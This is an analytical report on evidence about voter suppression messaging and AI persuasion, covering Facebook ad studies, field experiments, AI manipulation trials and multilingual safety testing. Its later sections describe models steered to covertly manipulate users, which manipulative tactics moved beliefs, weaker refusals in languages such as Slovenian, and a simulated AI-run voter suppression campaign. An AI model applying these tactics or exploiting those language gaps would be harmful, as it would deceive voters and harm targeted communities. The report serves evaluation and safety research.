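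Part of the 1.86-point gap could come from unusually high turnout among people who saw ordinary political ads, because campaigns often advertise to likely voters. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* that people who had voted in 2016 saw more political ads in 2020 than those who had not.

The turnout data from "verified voting records" are also incomplete. A participant the firms could not find in the records might have abstained, or might have voted under a slightly different name or address. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model to fill these gaps. Their main comparison covers 8,548 people. If the analysis had counted each person as either a voter or a nonvoter, the standard error would be at least one percentage point. The published figures imply about 0.7, probably because some people were assigned an estimated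 probability of voting. With a standard error of one point, the 1.86-point gap would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### What else could explain the gap

Exposure to ads is only partly free of self-selection. Kim and colleagues argue that people choose which accounts to follow but not which ads they see. However, the IRA targeted people by their interests, which Facebook inferred partly from what they had liked and clicked on, and Facebook tends to show an ad to the people it predicts will respond. Someone who had already lost faith in both candidates might be more likely both to see a boycott ad and to stay at home, even if the ad had no effect. The survey covered candidate preferences and ideology, but it could not have recorded everything Facebook knew.

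The 2012 test can't rule out changes between the two elections. Black turnout fell by about seven points nationally from 2012, when Barack Obama was on the ballot, to 2016. If disappointment with the 2016 candidates made some people both more receptive to boycott messages and less likely to vote, their 2012 records would not show it.

People who saw the ads may also have seen the IRA's unpaid posts, or heard similar arguments from friends. The gap could then be the effect of a wider campaign, which would still be a harm of manipulation but not of the ads alone.

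The researchers' sensitivity analysis suggested that hidden factors were unlikely to explain the whole gap, but in their article they still urge caution about cause and effect. Kim was less cautious in the interview with The Badger Herald, calling the study "a smoking gun that closes and ends the discussion".

### The 14-point and 17-point figures

Much of the coverage focused on a larger number for the most heavily targeted group, nonwhite voters in minority-majority counties of battleground states. Turnout among members of this group who saw suppression ads was 14.2 points lower than among unexposed white voters in white-majority counties of non-battleground states. The groups differ in race, county and state as well as exposure. White turnout nationally was about 12 points higher than nonwhite turnout in 2016, so a gap of about this size could exist without any ads.

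Some reports described the comparison wrongly. Petrova (2026), in *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout*, reported a drop in turnout relative to people who had not seen the ads, but did not mention that those people were white and lived elsewhere. The Badger Herald incorrectly said the comparison was with white voters in the same states.

The 17.3-point figure is a better estimate of the ads' effect because it compares exposed and unexposed people within the targeted group, but it is implausibly large. *Big if true* (Gelman, Bullock and Sood, 2026) gives the usual range for interventions meant to raise turnout as zero to four points. Lowering turnout could be easier than raising it, but an effect more than four times the top of that range needs strong evidence. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for some subgroups are imprecise.

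The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If they come from the same model, turnout was about three points higher among unexposed people in the targeted group than among unexposed white people elsewhere. That would reverse the national pattern, and the article describes turnout in minority-majority counties as generally low. Perhaps the targeted group contained so few unexposed people that a few unusual ones distorted the result.

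### Where the 4.7 million lost votes come from

Kim and colleagues write that the 1.86-point gap "amounts to approximately 4.7 million fewer votes nationally". The United States had 244.8 million adults in 2016, and 1.9% of that is 4.65 million. The calculation therefore treats every adult as if they had seen a suppression ad, including noncitizens, who could not vote.

The balancing method estimates the effect on people who were exposed, so the right calculation multiplies the 1.86 points by the number of people exposed. The 4.7 million figure is equivalent to setting e, the share exposed, to 100% in the formula for group harm. The article's main text does not give that share. If it was half, the loss would be about 2.3 million votes, and if it was a tenth, about 460,000. Both totals would still depend on the ads having caused the entire gap.

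The article makes a similar mistake with Clinton's lead over Donald Trump in the popular vote, which it gives as 2%, or 4.9 million votes. Her lead was about 2.9 million. The larger number is 2% of all adults, most of whom voted for someone else or did not vote.

Barncard repeats the 4.7 million figure immediately after describing the 14-point gap, so readers could think that many people in the targeted communities lost their votes. The figure comes from extrapolating the average effect to the whole country, so it is not an estimate of the harm to any particular community.

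### Whether the Twitter study contradicts this

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between Russian Twitter posts and Americans' attitudes or votes, but they did not specifically test whether the posts kept people from voting. They surveyed people in April and October 2016, then asked after the election whether and how they had voted. Their main measure was whether a person who had preferred Clinton moved towards Trump, or the reverse. Abstention appeared only in a broader measure, which treated a Clinton supporter who stayed at home the same as one who switched to Trump or a third party.

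| | Kim and colleagues | Eady and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Facebook | Twitter |
| Messages | Paid ads classed as suppression, from any undisclosed sponsor | All posts from Russian influence accounts |
| Measure of exposure | Ads recorded by a browser tool | Posts that could have appeared in a person's feed |
| Most exposed group | Nonwhite people in minority-majority counties of battleground states | Strong Republicans |
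| Outcome | Voting records, with gaps filled by a model | Survey answers about issues, candidates and voting |
| People in main analysis | 8,548 | 1,496 |
| Main voting result | Turnout 1.86 points lower among exposed people | Trump's vote 0.18 points lower, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78 |

The two studies are compatible. Eady and colleagues' results depend mostly on the few people, largely committed Republicans, who saw many Russian posts. Eady and colleagues say the relationship might have been different if other people had received the posts. Their study also combined all kinds of IRA content, most of which did not discourage voting.

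Their sample was also too small to detect an effect on turnout of the size Kim's team reported. About 63% of the respondents, roughly 940 people, had at least one Russian post in their feeds, and about 550 had none. A simple comparison of turnout between these groups would have a margin of error of about five points, so a 1.86-point difference would usually go undetected.

Eady and colleagues could set tighter limits on how much the posts affected vote choice. In 95% of their simulations, the posts raised Trump's vote by less than 0.7 points across the whole sample, compared with his winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin. In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained about 25 times as many posts from national news outlets as from the Russian accounts, and nine times as many from politicians. These findings are good evidence that the Twitter campaign did not change many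 people's choice of candidate, but weak evidence about whether Facebook ads kept Black voters at home.

### Experiments with real campaign ads

Field experiments deal with confounding by assigning ads at random. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing demobilisation. Acronym, a left-leaning group, spent $8.9 million over eight months on ads against Trump in five battleground states and randomly withheld them from a control group of voters. Voters in the treatment group were shown an average of 754 ads each.

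On average, the ads had no detectable effect on turnout. Among people who leaned towards Trump, turnout fell by an estimated 0.3 points, but the standard error was also 0.3, so this could easily be chance. Among people who leaned towards Joe Biden, it rose by 0.4 points. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, so the ads probably shifted who voted, but only slightly. The experiment included more than 230,000 Black and nearly 180,000 Latino voters, and its estimated effects by race were small and not statistically significant.

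These results make Kim and colleagues' largest estimates harder to believe. If their total of 59,771 suppression ads counts each showing separately, the average participant saw only about five. It would be surprising if so few ads lowered turnout by 17 points when hundreds of attack ads barely changed it. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's Facebook ads could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to decide the 2016 election.

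However, Acronym's ads were ordinary political criticism. They did not impersonate Trump supporters, call for a boycott or give false instructions. The experiment also did not test messages that seem to come from a trusted member of the reader's own community, which might be more effective.

The same limitation applies to a 2020 experiment by Allcott, Kim and many others, which removed political ads from people's feeds for six weeks. It included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and ruled out effects on turnout larger than about 0.7 points. The researchers found no significant difference between Black or Hispanic participants and others. But most of the ads came from people's own parties, and nearly half of the presidential ads asked for donations, so the experiment measured the effect of ordinary political advertising. If a few participants would otherwise have seen suppression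 ads, the effect on them would have been lost in the average.

### False polling places in Canada

The best evidence about false voting instructions comes from Canada's 2011 federal election. Callers reportedly asked people whether they supported the Conservatives. Later, some of those who said no received a recorded message, supposedly from the election authority, that their polling station had moved. Canadians can vote only at their assigned station, so anyone who believed the message could have gone somewhere they were not allowed to vote. In 2013 the Federal Court found fraud in six ridings (electoral districts), but found that it had not changed the results, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Robocalls Raise Concern Over Charter Right to Vote* (2013).

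Cornwall and Kessler looked for an effect in polling-station results. Between 2008 and 2011, turnout at stations in opposition areas fell compared with stations in Conservative areas. This could have had many causes, so they checked whether the relative fall was steeper in 27 ridings where people had reported misleading or harassing calls. It was steeper there, and the difference was equivalent to about three percentage points of turnout, or 2,500 voters in each riding. The lower end of their confidence interval was about 1,000 voters.

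This estimate averages over everyone in a riding, including people who received no call. If the calls reached half the voters, about 6% of recipients must have stayed home because of them. If the calls reached a tenth, 30% of recipients must have stayed home, which is much harder to believe.

The result also depended on which ridings the researchers included. The number of ridings with complaints grew to 77 as the scandal spread, and with later lists the estimated effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cornwall and Kessler considered the early list more reliable because it apparently came from inside the election authority. Later complaints may have come from people who reinterpreted an ordinary campaign call after seeing the news. That explanation is reasonable, but the estimate is not robust, because it holds for only one list.

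They also describe a 2011 experiment by Barton that avoided the ethical problem by using a mock election on a university campus. False information about its timing cut turnout by half, but the effect disappeared when participants had been warned about possible misinformation. Students have little reason to check the date of a mock election, so the effect in a real one would probably be smaller.

### Why discouraging a vote may be easier than changing one

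In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Digital vote suppression efforts are targeting marginalized groups, report warns*, Kim says that persuading people is very hard but that it is "easy to suppress turnout" among marginalised groups. A standard model of voting, which William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed in 1968, helps explain why. It describes the net reward from voting as

R = pB − C + D

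B is how much better off a voter would be if their preferred candidate won, and p is the chance that their vote decides the result. C is the cost of voting, including time, travel and any risk. D is the satisfaction of voting itself, such as from fulfilling a duty or showing loyalty to a community. A person votes if R is above zero. Because p is tiny in a national election, the decision depends mostly on C and D.

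To win over an opponent's supporter, a campaign has to reverse that person's view of which candidate is better, but to keep them at home it only has to push R, the net reward of voting, below zero. A threat of arrest or debt collection raises C, the burden of voting, and a boycott call that presents abstention as loyalty to the community lowers D, the sense of duty to vote. For people who already face long queues or distrust elections, R may be close to zero, so a small change could be enough to keep them from voting.

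A false instruction can keep someone from voting without changing R, and the error it causes only has to last until the polls close. By contrast, someone who hears a false claim about a candidate weeks before the election has time to forget it or find a correction.

Suppression is not necessarily easy, though. Many people vote out of habit, and campaigns, relatives and churches remind them to do so. Suppressing a vote also changes the margin between two candidates by one, half as much as switching it. Boycott calls work only if they persuade readers that abstaining is worthwhile. A believable false instruction that reaches many people just before the deadline is the most likely way to cause large losses.

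In Wisconsin Public Radio's *Racially-targeted voter suppression ads likely decreased 2016 election turnout*, Kim said that AI makes the study more relevant to the 2026 midterms. AI could increase exposure to suppression messages by making them cheaper to produce, but the 2016 data can't show whether an AI-written message is more likely than a human-written one to keep its reader from voting.

### Evidence of fear and distrust

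The clearest evidence that suppression messages frighten people is still the testimony of the plaintiffs who sued over the 2020 robocall. Complaints are an unreliable measure of how many other people such messages affect. In a Canadian poll taken after the 2011 scandal broke, 4% of respondents strongly agreed that they had received a call meant to confuse them about their polling station. That share would equal about a million people, but the calls were national news by then, and some respondents may have misremembered.

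Evidence on distrust is mixed. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, removing political ads had no detectable effect on whether people thought elections were legitimate. The measure included whether elections were free from foreign influence and whether all adult citizens had an equal opportunity to vote. But the ads were mostly ordinary ones, and six weeks may be too short to change a belief formed over decades.

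Distrust can also come before exposure. Kim told Barncard that suppression campaigns aim at communities that already distrust government and elections, partly because of past barriers to voting. If a survey found that people who had seen suppression ads were more distrustful, the ads might have caused the distrust, or the sponsors might have targeted people who already felt it.

Publicity about manipulation can also create distrust. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which made the 2016 result seem less legitimate, but they did not measure this. If they are right, the campaign could have affected people who never saw a Russian post, and exaggerated claims about millions of lost votes could add to the harm.

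## Who takes part in experiments on AI persuasion and manipulation

Experiments with language models avoid the main weakness of Kim's Facebook study because researchers randomly choose who talks to a model. But their estimates of t, the average effect on the people exposed, apply to the participants, most of whom are English-speaking adults who do paid tasks online.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

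Akbulut and colleagues ran an unusually broad set of experiments at Google DeepMind with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. They recruited 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India) through crowd-working platforms, which pay members small sums for short online tasks. In each country, they ran separate studies on public policy, finance and health.

Participants first rated their view on an issue from 0 to 100, such as whether the US government should stop funding public broadcasters. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in a particular direction. In the "explicit steering" condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, they gave it the goal but no tactics, and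 told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.

Participants then marked their view again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale they already leaned towards, such as from 60 to 80. They counted it as switched if the person crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards had argued for.

Participants in each study also faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and stake extra money on the investments they had chosen. In the health studies, they could consult an adviser and trade some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told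 participants so at the end.

The table compares the model with the cards. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of an outcome (the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not) were twice as high with the model. The first figure in each cell is for explicit steering and the second is for non-explicit steering. Results in brackets were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
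|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | (1.04) / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / (0.79) |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | (1.20) / (1.16) | (1.07) / (1.05) |
| Gave up or staked money | (1.25) / (1.25) | 1.52 / 1.38 | (1.16) / (1.02) |

The model was most effective in finance. Among people who initially preferred the other investment, 35% switched after reading the cards, compared with 62% after talking to the non-explicitly steered model and 65% after talking to the explicitly steered one. In the policy studies, the figures were 31%, 46% and about 49%. Because the cards were one-sided, these comparisons measure what a conversation adds to a written argument. The effect would probably be larger compared with no persuasion.

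In health, the non-explicitly steered model strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues think the model's built-in caution about health may have made it duller, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards also took the form of reviews by ordinary users, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. If people found the reviews more convincing because they came from ordinary users, a message that seems to come from a peer may be hard for a chatbot to beat. The experiment can't confirm this, because the subject and the type of card changed together.

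### More manipulation without more success

In the policy conversations, an automated grader found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the explicitly steered model's replies and 8.8% of the non-explicitly steered model's, but their effects did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Across the three subjects, only three of 12 comparisons between the two versions showed a significant difference, one in finance and two in health.

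People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it cast doubt on sources around them or maligned another group. No tactic was significantly associated with signing a petition or donating. The researchers did not assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues' definition of maligning includes scapegoating, or unfairly blaming a group for something bad, so the result for maligning matters for communities. The experiment measured effects on participants' beliefs, so it would not capture harm to the group blamed.

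### What the comparison with India measures

Akbulut and colleagues compared each pair of countries on four outcomes in each of the three subjects. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy studies, for example, Indian participants were more likely to sign petitions and donate, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. British and American participants did not differ significantly in seven of 12 comparisons. The paper's text gives this figure as nine of 14, but its table lists only 12.

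The researchers conclude that results from one place may not apply elsewhere. That is probably right, but these tests don't establish it for AI manipulation, because they combine people who talked to Gemini with people who only read cards. Suppose 30% of Britons and 50% of Indians sign a petition after reading the cards, and Gemini raises both figures by ten points. The combined data would show a large difference between the countries, even though Gemini had the same effect in both.

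Testing whether Gemini has more influence in India would require comparing its advantage over the cards in each country, but the published odds ratios combine all three.

Even the difference in overall rates has several possible explanations. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while Americans considered public broadcasting, Medicaid and facial recognition. Participants could donate a bonus of ₹180 (about $2) in India and $3 in the US. People in the two countries may also differ in how readily they sign petitions or choose the ends of a scale.

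The paper prints the Indian materials in English and does not state which language participants used. If the studies were in English, they excluded most of the country, because only about one in ten Indians reported speaking English in the 2011 census. The paper does not break down participants by age, education, religion or caste. India's constitution recognises 22 languages, so "India" is a very broad category for identifying which communities a model might harm.

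The American and British samples raise the same problem. One of the cards about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, warned that work requirements would widen racial disparities. Cards about facial recognition pointed out that it can be less accurate for people of colour. Black participants had a different stake in these arguments from white participants and may have responded differently, but the published results don't divide participants any further than by country.

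Akbulut and colleagues leave manipulation that exploits vulnerable groups to future work. They also exclude using a model to write material for an influence campaign, although an operative trying to reach Black or immigrant voters would most likely want a model for that purpose. Google has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, but King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, cautions that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them.

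### Countries and languages in other trials

The largest trial, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people, all in the UK. Participants were adults fluent in English, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They also had to pass a writing test before starting. The test makes sense for an experiment based on typed conversation, but it excludes people who speak English well and write it badly.

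*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) covered more countries, with experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, plus one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The conversations in Poland were in Polish, so not all the evidence on AI persuasion comes from English. But Polish is the majority language of a European country and has plenty of text for training models, so a result in Polish is weak evidence about persuasion in Hmong or Haitian Creole.

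The table covers four of the larger trials.

| Trial | Participants | Country and language | Recruitment | Main outcomes | Differences reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 | UK, US and India; Indian materials printed in English | Crowd-working platforms | Beliefs, petitions, advice and small payments | Between countries, with AI and card groups combined |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | UK; fluent English required | Prolific, with a writing test | Agreement with political statements | Larger shifts among people who disagreed at first |
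| Lin and colleagues | 2,306 in the US, 1,530 in Canada, 2,118 in Poland | Three countries; Polish in Poland | Prolific and CloudResearch Connect in the US | Candidate preference, vote choice, stated likelihood of voting | Trust in AI in Canada; age in Poland |
| Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* | Nearly 3,700 | US | Sample roughly matched to the census by age, gender and race | Views on political issues | Messages tailored to the reader not clearly better |

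Lin and colleagues provide better evidence than DeepMind that the setting matters, because they estimated the models' effect separately in each country. In the US, the share of people who said they would vote for a candidate was two or three percentage points higher among those who talked to a model supporting that candidate than among those who talked to one supporting the opponent. The difference was eight to ten points in Canada and six to nine in the first round of the Polish election.

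Nationality may not be the reason, since the Americans were discussing Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, about whom most already had a firm opinion. The Massachusetts experiment suggests how much prior opinions matter. Among 193 people without strong views on psychedelics, those who talked to the model arguing for legalisation ended up 23 points more favourable, on a 100-point scale, than those who talked to the one arguing against.

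People may therefore be easiest to influence on subjects they have thought little about. The rules for returning a mail ballot could be one such subject, especially for first-time voters, but Lin and colleagues did not test false claims about voting procedures. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, describes the models as instructed to stay respectful and fact-based, whereas a voter suppression campaign would give a model very different instructions.

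Accounts also differ on what participants knew. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they knew the AI would try to persuade them. The researchers' own account of the US experiment describes something closer to covert influence, because they told participants that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how people and AI interact, then disclosed the model's instructions afterwards.

### Differences by race, age, education and language

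The clearest findings about particular kinds of people come from an exploratory analysis by Lin and colleagues. They used a causal forest, which repeatedly divides a sample by characteristics such as age or income to find people who respond differently to a treatment. In Canada, the most important characteristic was trust in AI, and the conversation had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more. In Poland, the most important characteristic was age, and the conversation had a smaller effect on older people.

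The finding about age is evidence against the idea that older people are the easiest to mislead, at least in a typed political conversation. It doesn't conflict with evidence that older Americans shared more fake news, because sharing depends partly on what people see and enjoy passing on. The Polish study also included only older people who were willing to chat with a computer for research.

Lin and colleagues included education and income in both analyses, and ethnicity in the Canadian one, but none of these ranked first. This is weak evidence against large differences, especially for ethnicity, because a causal forest is unlikely to detect an unusual response in a small group. The Canadian analysis also used only the 766 people who had completed the standard version of the conversation.

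Experiments with conventional advertising provide better evidence on race. The two large American experiments on political ads in 2020 found no clear differences by race in how the ads affected turnout, but this may not be true of chatbots.

Research on personalisation provides indirect evidence about whether groups respond differently to the same message. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, notes that tailoring messages only makes sense if they do, which earlier research disputes. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information such as a person's initial attitude and, in some versions, age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

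Some groups may be more persuadable than others even if tailoring arguments to each group adds little. If every argument shifted recent immigrants' views twice as much as those of people born in the country, tailoring would add nothing, but immigrants would still be at greater risk.

The effect of first language is harder still to study, because many trials exclude non-native speakers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 386 Americans took advice from either a language model or another person, who argued for a right or wrong answer. All participants had to speak English as a first language, which keeps misunderstandings from affecting the results. But the experiment can't show whether someone who learned English as an adult would find it harder to notice when fluent advice is wrong, or would be more cautious about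 it.

### Who online panels miss

In small trials, several reasonable recruitment rules can together narrow the sample. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), an experiment on whether a lesson about AI helps people resist persuasion, recruited only English-speaking US residents who had completed at least ten Prolific tasks and had an approval rating of at least 85%. Of the 469 people who started, 156 left or failed an initial attention check. Another 37 failed a second check, and two exceeded the conversation length limit.

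The remaining 274 included a fair share of Black participants, at 13%. But only two people had not finished high school, compared with roughly one in ten US adults, and only 12 were 65 or over, compared with more than a fifth of US adults. The published breakdown by race has no Latino category.

Participants also tend to know AI well. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in language models, recruited people on Prolific who were interested in asking AI for advice. Over half of its 488 participants used AI daily or almost daily, and only about three had never used it. This group suits a study of how chatbots influence their users, but it would be a poor one for predicting how an AI-written voice message affects someone who has never knowingly used AI.

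In the US, more than 25 million people speak English less than "very well", so a trial in English excludes many of the people whom a campaign in Spanish or Vietnamese would target. Online panels also miss people who lack a reliable internet connection or can't read a long typed reply. The threats in the 2020 robocall were likely to frighten people who avoid official databases, as Gene Steinberg did when he left the voter register after the call. Such people are also unlikely to give personal details to a survey company, though this is an inference.

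PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that Argyle and colleagues roughly matched their sample to the census. Matching prevents an almost entirely white sample and allows comparisons by race if the groups are large enough. But a sample can have the right number of people from each group and still represent a group poorly. For example, the Latino members of an English-language panel don't represent Latinos who speak only Spanish.

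A referee for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) raised a similar concern, warning in the journal's review file that people who choose to chat with an AI may be more open to its arguments than voters in general. The referee also asked how well the sample represented American voters and suggested breaking down the results by age, education and race. The draft under review covered only the US, and the published version added Canada and Poland.

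These gaps could bias the estimates in either direction. If trust in AI increases its influence, as the Canadian analysis suggests, a panel of enthusiastic users will overstate the effect on everyone else. But frequent users may know that chatbots make things up, and people outside the panels may have fewer ways to check a claim in their own language.

An English-language panel is sometimes the right sample. English-speaking Americans are a reasonable group for measuring how far a chatbot can turn people against Haitian immigrants, but a poor one for measuring whether a message in Haitian Creole can frighten those immigrants away from the polls.

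### Whether any experiment measures abstention

Most trials measure opinions. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested AI-written messages on 4,829 people and recorded their attitudes to policies such as a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models by testing arguments about immigration and the minimum wage on 19,145 participants. DeepMind's studies did measure actions, including signing a petition, which is different from staying away from a polling station.

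Lin and colleagues came closer. They told the models to try to change people's interest in voting, with different instructions for a candidate's supporters and opponents. Participants rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then told them about the manipulation, reminded them that voting was an important right and pointed them to official election websites.

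Talking to a model on their own side slightly raised US participants' stated likelihood of voting, by 2.6 points for Trump supporters and 2.4 points for Harris supporters. In the standard version of the Canadian experiment, neither candidate's supporters were significantly more likely to say they would vote after talking to their own side's model than after talking to the opponent's. In Poland, only Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters were.

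Talking to the opposing side's model did not make Americans less likely to say they would vote. Harris supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose 0.4 points after they talked to the pro-Trump model, and Trump supporters' rose 0.2 points after they talked to the pro-Harris model. Neither change was statistically significant, and the confidence intervals exclude an average fall of even one point. This is some reassurance that a polite argument for the other candidate doesn't stop people from voting, but it is little evidence about the effect of a threat, a false election date or a call to boycott the election from someone who seems to belong to the reader's community.

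The participants were also unusually hard to discourage from voting. At least half of the Americans on each side started at 100 on the scale of voting likelihood, meaning they would definitely vote. Within this group, the stated likelihood of people who talked to their own side's model differed by less than one point from that of people who talked to the opponent's. Among those who started lower, the gap was four points for Trump supporters and five for Harris supporters. Suppression campaigns target people who might vote but aren't certain to, and the sample contained relatively few of them.

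Lin and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if the election were held that day, with three options for not voting: by choice, in protest, or for reasons outside their control. These options could distinguish people persuaded by a call to boycott from people who expect an obstacle to voting. Their published analysis of the question covers only votes for Harris and Trump. A referee pointed out that the draft had no measure of actual turnout. Kim's team has shown that researchers can match consenting participants to voting records, so a future trial could check whether people who said they would vote actually did.

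## Which languages, claims and graders automated safety tests use

An automated safety test needs no human participants, so it could cover communities that online panels miss. Testers assemble prompts, such as requests for a false message about a polling place, and send them to a model. A grader, usually another language model, then labels each answer, for example as compliance or refusal. The score is the share of answers with a given label.

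An automated safety test can miss harms to a community at any step. The prompts may be in languages its members don't use, or leave out the falsehoods that circulate among or about them. The model may answer in the wrong language or produce nonsense. The automated grader may misjudge answers in a language it handles poorly. The final score may hide the community's results by combining them with those of much larger groups.

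### Languages in public datasets

Most public safety datasets contain only English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 of them and found that 113 were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese, and there was one each in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French. The remaining 16 combined English with at least one other language. One dataset covered 106 languages, but its test cases were machine translations from English. The other 143 covered 31 languages between them.

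The review stops at December 2024, and some later datasets, such as the eight-language GlobalLies, are broader. But 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 took some or all of their material from earlier ones, so gaps in the English originals tend to persist.

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, since many languages have very few speakers, most of whom also use a larger one. It is more useful to check whether a benchmark includes languages in which people already run manipulation campaigns. AILuminate, a widely used benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of harm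 in English, French and Chinese. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Spanish is on neither list, although it is by far the most common language in the United States after English.

A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests in English can still answer many of them in other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. The model gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests in English and 2.3% in Polish, but 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. The gap was much smaller for the larger 70B version, which gave harmful answers to 3.3% in English and 7.4% in Slovenian, its worst language. Automated graders produced all these figures, so some of the differences could come from the graders.

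Testing only in English would matter less if safety training in English carried over to other languages. To test this, Krasnodębska and colleagues took copies of the two models with their refusals removed and retrained them on examples of good refusals. After retraining only in English, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests, compared with 1.5% after retraining in all 12 languages. The 12-language training also used 12 times as many examples, which may explain part of the difference. In the smaller model, English-only training worked slightly better on average than training in all 12. So safety training in English can carry over, but a developer would have to test the other languages to know whether it had.

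### Languages in companies' own tests

AI companies describe their own tests in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results on election integrity slightly below those of the previous model, Claude Opus 5, though within the margin of error. The new model also did worse in longer conversations about influence operations. The card's executive summary doesn't break these results down by language, so a reader can't tell from it whether the decline was the same in Spanish as in English.

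Anthropic also tests whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, an online summary of the test, the model gets tools for posting on simulated social media platforms, where it has to deal with moderation and opponents. One of the two scenarios is a voter suppression campaign that uses astroturfing, or faking grassroots opinion. This test is closer to the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency than one that requests a single post at a time.

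Anthropic runs this test on a version of the model with reduced safety training, so the result shows what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed, not how often the public version would refuse. The Opus 5.5 version was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1. How much the test tells us about a particular community depends on the simulated voters. For example, it can show how well a model passes as a member of a Spanish-speaking community only if those voters speak Spanish.

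### What translated prompts leave out

The easiest way to test another language is to translate English prompts, but a translated prompt can lose its meaning. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with government teams from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The teams produced over 6,000 new translations of existing prompts and tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), but not manipulation.

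One Telugu prompt, taken from a Japanese dataset, asked whether a man living in Yokohama was the biological parent of someone called Mika. Few Telugu speakers would have reason to ask this. The model's reply switched between Telugu and English, made no sense, and included a passage about the actress Reese Witherspoon. A nonsensical reply like this reveals no private information, but it is weak evidence of how a more fluent model would handle the same request.

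Canada's team tested Cantonese and judged the replies as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, whose copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was acceptable. The team also had to rewrite much of the machine translation, which kept slipping into Mandarin.

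Translating test prompts is a bigger problem for manipulation than for most other harms, because a false rumour is dangerous only if people find it believable and relevant. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in any language, so a translated request for them is still a useful test. Translating "the election has moved to Wednesday" into Chinese tests whether a model will write a familiar lie in Chinese, but an English prompt set would probably not include the 2020 WeChat rumour about troops and riots. The Frontier Model Forum makes the general point that translated benchmarks can miss "harms without English analogues".

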